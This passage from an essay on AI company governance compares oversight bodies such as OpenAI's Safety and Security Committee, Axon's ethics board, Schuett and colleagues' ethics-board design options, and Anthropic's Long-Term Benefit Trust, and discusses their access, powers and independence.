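Patient and consumer representatives can have conflicts of interest too. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines the advocacy groups behind these members, because drug companies fund some of the groups and the FDA has scrutinized those ties less closely than scientists' ties. An AI company that gives a seat to a campaign group should ask who pays for the group. Axon's other solution, a separate group of community leaders, avoids asking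 one person to both represent the public and judge technical evidence. But a separate group can end up commenting on products after the experts have settled the important questions.

### Power without access, and access without power

The power to delay a project is of little use if an oversight body learns of the project late. Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve powerful models before release, but it learned of the GPT-4 test in India from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, when users already had the model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar power, and executives brief it before each major release. Its chair testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its questions had caused others.

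The committee's advantage may disappear outside launches, since there is no public evidence that it heard about the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. A better rule would make the company wait for the oversight body's answer before a test or launch, so that failing to tell the body could not count as permission.

Full access changes little if the people who have it can neither decide nor publish. Google's Responsible Innovation team could examine Bard before its launch, which was more access than Axon's outside advisers had to most products. The team's director reportedly overruled its objections, which became public only through the press. Axon's advisers, however, published their case against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon accepted it the same day.

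The comparison makes publication look somewhat more effective than it is, because Google was racing to catch up with ChatGPT, whereas Axon had no face recognition product ready to sell. Three years later, Axon tweeted its board's unanimous objection to armed school drones and continued with the plan until members resigned. Publishing a board's advice works when it reaches someone, such as a customer or a regulator, who can penalize the company for ignoring it.

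Transluce's terms at OpenAI combine the two routes, since the Safety and Security Committee will receive even the findings that Transluce cannot publish. The protection then depends on whether the committee acts on those unpublished findings.

### Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's design options

*How to design an AI ethics board* divides the design into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. Schuett and colleagues wrote the paper in April 2023, so readers can check its answers against later cases.

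Schuett and colleagues list six possible responsibilities for a board: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping to assess particular risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. Companies have now tried some version of all six, and a narrow task seems easier to do well. DeepMind Health's panel commissioned a useful security review of one app, whereas Google expected its council to discuss all of its AI in four meetings. But a narrow task leaves gaps, and Schuett and colleagues warn that staff may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board.

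On *structure*, they contrast an external board, which can bind the company by contract, with an internal one, which knows the company better. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fits neither description well. Its power over OpenAI Group comes from a contract, but OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation share nearly all their directors, so legal separation brought less independence than their account of external boards would suggest. Their prediction that few companies would accept a powerful outside board has held up well. Among the companies in the table, only Meta volunteered to be bound by outside rulings, and the approval right at OpenAI became part of a legal agreement when two attorneys general negotiated over the company's restructuring.

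Most of the boards studied had between 10 and 20 members. A small board can reach agreement faster, but one member's conflict of interest then matters more. Executives are more likely to listen to senior members, while junior people often do the actual work. OpenAI's arrangement combines the two. Assessors read the records, and directors receive some of the results.

The advice on decisions covers procedural details that matter, such as when a board can call an urgent meeting. A board that can do so only when the company asks cannot respond properly to an emergency. The rules of Meta's Oversight Board allow special meetings in emergencies.

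For *resources*, they recommend indirect funding and several sources of information, including "informal coffee chats with employees". DeepMind Health's panel shows the value of giving members money they can spend without permission. OpenAI goes against the advice on informal chats by limiting which employees Apollo may talk to.

Schuett and colleagues recognise that a company may delay giving its board information, but they do not propose a deadline for telling the board about a new project. Axon's board and the Deployment Safety Board both needed such a deadline. Schuett and colleagues describe an ethics board as an extra layer of defence whose value depends mostly on its members, and they do not claim that a good design is enough.

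### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Schuett and colleagues also suggested that a company could let its ethics board appoint one or more directors. Anthropic adopted a similar idea later in 2023. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special Class T share that has no economic value but lets the trustees elect directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The board has since grown to seven. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority.

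The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks but do not run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the board would then have to overrule the executives. This is probably too slow to stop a launch that is days away. The trustees' power over board seats may still matter over months, because they can replace a director who repeatedly ignores them.

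Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) shows that another special share will give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including electing the directors the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees have the most influence when the founders disagree among themselves or have left.

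He also calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' backgrounds support this view. According to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, Stubbs, a physicist, joined in October 2026 alongside Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. None of the four is best known for work on AI safety, although the filing lists it among the Trust's intended fields of expertise. Turnover has been high. Two founding trustees left in January, when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, and he too appears to have left by October, when one of the five seats was still empty.

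The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they are freer than Kaplan to accept a costly delay. Unlike most directors of the OpenAI Foundation, they also do not sit on the board of the company they oversee. But the Trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

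Anthropic's board now also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the committee has authority over releases, it gives the trustees their most direct way to influence a release, because they could replace a committee member whom they had elected to the board.
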